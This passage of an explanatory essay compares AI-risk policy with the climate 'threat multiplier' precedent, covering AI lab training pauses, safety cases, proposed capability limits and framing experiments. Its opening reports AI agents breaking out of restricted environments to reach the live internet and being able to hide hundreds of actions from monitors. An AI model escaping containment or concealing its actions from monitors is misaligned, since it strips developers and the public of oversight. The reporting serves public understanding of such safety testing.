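The next pause followed a configuration error that gave a research model limited internet access in September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. After repairs, the company said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

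Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also reported in October that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the groups it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Some of these emergency measures have since become policy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes training without live internet access and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company also held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based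 argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it can't yet match the rigor of safety cases in those industries.

Anthropic's delay in November was different, because no incident prompted it. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei postponed the initial training of the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He also proposed laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* adds that he wants companies to have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve its successors. Anthropic has begun with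 a voluntary 14-day wait. Critics of Amodei's earlier proposals had asked whether tighter rules would simply protect the established companies.

Hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argued that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond human understanding. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits.

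These are remedies for a direct source of harm, and nearly all of them are still voluntary, though the courts may change that. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems.

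### What the climate phrase left behind

The climate precedent suggests that getting a remedy into law matters a great deal. In January 2008 the request Warner and Clinton had pressed for became law, requiring the Pentagon to consider climate change in its main strategy documents. A defence act that Donald Trump signed in December 2017 went further, calling climate change "a direct threat" to national security and ordering the Pentagon to report on the bases most at risk. When some House Republicans tried to delete the passage, 46 other Republicans voted with the Democrats to keep it.

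The resulting 2019 report found that 53 of 79 important installations already faced recurrent flooding. The Pentagon later asked Congress for about $5.1 billion for climate-related work in the 2024 financial year, or 0.6% of its $842 billion request. Much of the climate money was meant for bases.

The phrase probably wasn't responsible for all of this. Hurricane Michael wrecked Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida in 2018, which was reason enough to build stronger roofs. That damage was direct, as is the flooding of runways, and "threat multiplier" doesn't cover direct damage. The phrase probably did more to get climate into strategy documents than to secure funding.

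The documents were easy to change. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order putting climate at the centre of foreign and security policy. In March the Pentagon cancelled 91 social science studies, including work on migration and the effects of climate change. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, wrote that his department "does not do climate change crap". Also in March, the intelligence agencies left climate change out of their annual threat assessment, which had regularly included it.

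Hegseth's department ordered climate change removed from plans and mission statements but still allowed staff to assess weather risks and make bases more resilient. Work on direct damage could therefore continue under another name, but research into drought and instability abroad, which "threat multiplier" originally referred to, lost its funding. The government also closed USAID, which had paid for much of the help for poor countries that the CNA board recommended, though its reasons had little to do with climate.

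AI policy has the same weakness when it relies on strategies and promises. A company can rewrite its safety framework, as OpenAI did in 2025, more easily than a government can repeal a law. Amodei himself argues that voluntary action by individual companies won't be enough.

### When soldiers take up a subject

Political scientists use the term securitisation for presenting an issue as a security threat, which puts security institutions in charge of it and justifies unusual measures. Critics object that a defence ministry tends to dwell on migration and to measure safety relative to rivals. They consider relative safety a poor measure for an atmosphere that everyone shares.

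This fear seems only partly justified for climate. The CNA board wanted to help poorer countries and burn less fuel, neither of which involves using force. The armed forces didn't take over climate policy, and the US military dropped the subject when the country's political leadership changed.

The objection is stronger for AI because AI, unlike drought, is something an army can buy. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A general who hears that AI multiplies the threats against him may reasonably conclude that he needs more of it, since it is also a force multiplier. Rivals who see him buying it can draw the same conclusion.

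Rivalry also limits how much anyone is willing to slow down. Amodei called a general pause undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also said that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up almost a quarter of a six-month lead, so each further delay is harder to defend if keeping the lead is the priority.

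Security language doesn't have to lead to a race, though. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, and later limited their nuclear weapons, because each feared for its own survival. If AI multiplies the threat from China, an American official will want to stay ahead. But if an AI agent can escape its builder's control, both governments have a reason to exchange warnings and agree on tests. "Direct source of harm" may therefore be the better phrase for diplomacy, even though "threat multiplier" sounds more moderate.

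### Whether the words persuade anyone

The usual defence of security language is that it reaches people other arguments have not. Goodman's phrase did this with generals, but it is less clear that security language works on the public.

In December 2010, communication researchers tested the idea on a nationally representative sample of 1,127 Americans. They sorted people into six groups, from those "Alarmed" about climate change to those "Dismissive" of it. They then randomly assigned each person one of three articles of about 610 words, each presenting climate change as a problem for either the environment, public health or national security. Readers clicked on each sentence that made them hopeful or angry.

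Across the whole sample, the health article produced the most hope and the least anger, while the security article produced the least hope and the most anger. The Doubtful and the Dismissive, who lean conservative, were angriest at the security article. One of the two sentences that annoyed them most was about the Pentagon's Quadrennial Defense Review naming global warming as a key issue, the kind of endorsement that was supposed to win them over. The researchers suspected that these readers felt someone was using national security, which they cared about, to promote a cause they rejected.

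This result is a reason for caution about the security framing but does not refute it. Only about 50 Dismissive people can have read the security article. The Alarmed were also angriest about that article, and their anger probably counts in favour of action. The experiment measured how readers felt about sentences in a news article, and the same words might work better coming from a retired admiral.

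Later evidence hasn't strengthened the case for the security argument. In one experiment, researchers paired four supposedly promising arguments for climate action, including national security, with a message denying climate change. The arguments had little or no effect on people's beliefs, but the denial message reduced belief in climate change. Indiana University's *Speaking through security or health* (2021), which reports a survey experiment with 1,115 people, also describes earlier findings on sceptical Americans as much more mixed for security arguments than for health arguments.

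With AI, people worry more that frightening language will distract the public than that it will annoy them. Some researchers argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none.

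The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. People rated those harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

One result did suggest that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after correction for the number of tests, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would have looked significant by chance even if every effect had been zero.

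Although people can worry about two risks at once, a government has to divide a limited budget between them. The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, so they can't show whether officials who prepare for an AI takeover neglect biased software or fraud. They also didn't compare "threat multiplier" with other descriptions of AI. To test the phrase, researchers could give officials the same facts about AI, randomly describe AI to them as either a threat multiplier or a direct source of harm, and ask them to divide a fixed budget between network repairs, policing and the inspection of developers.
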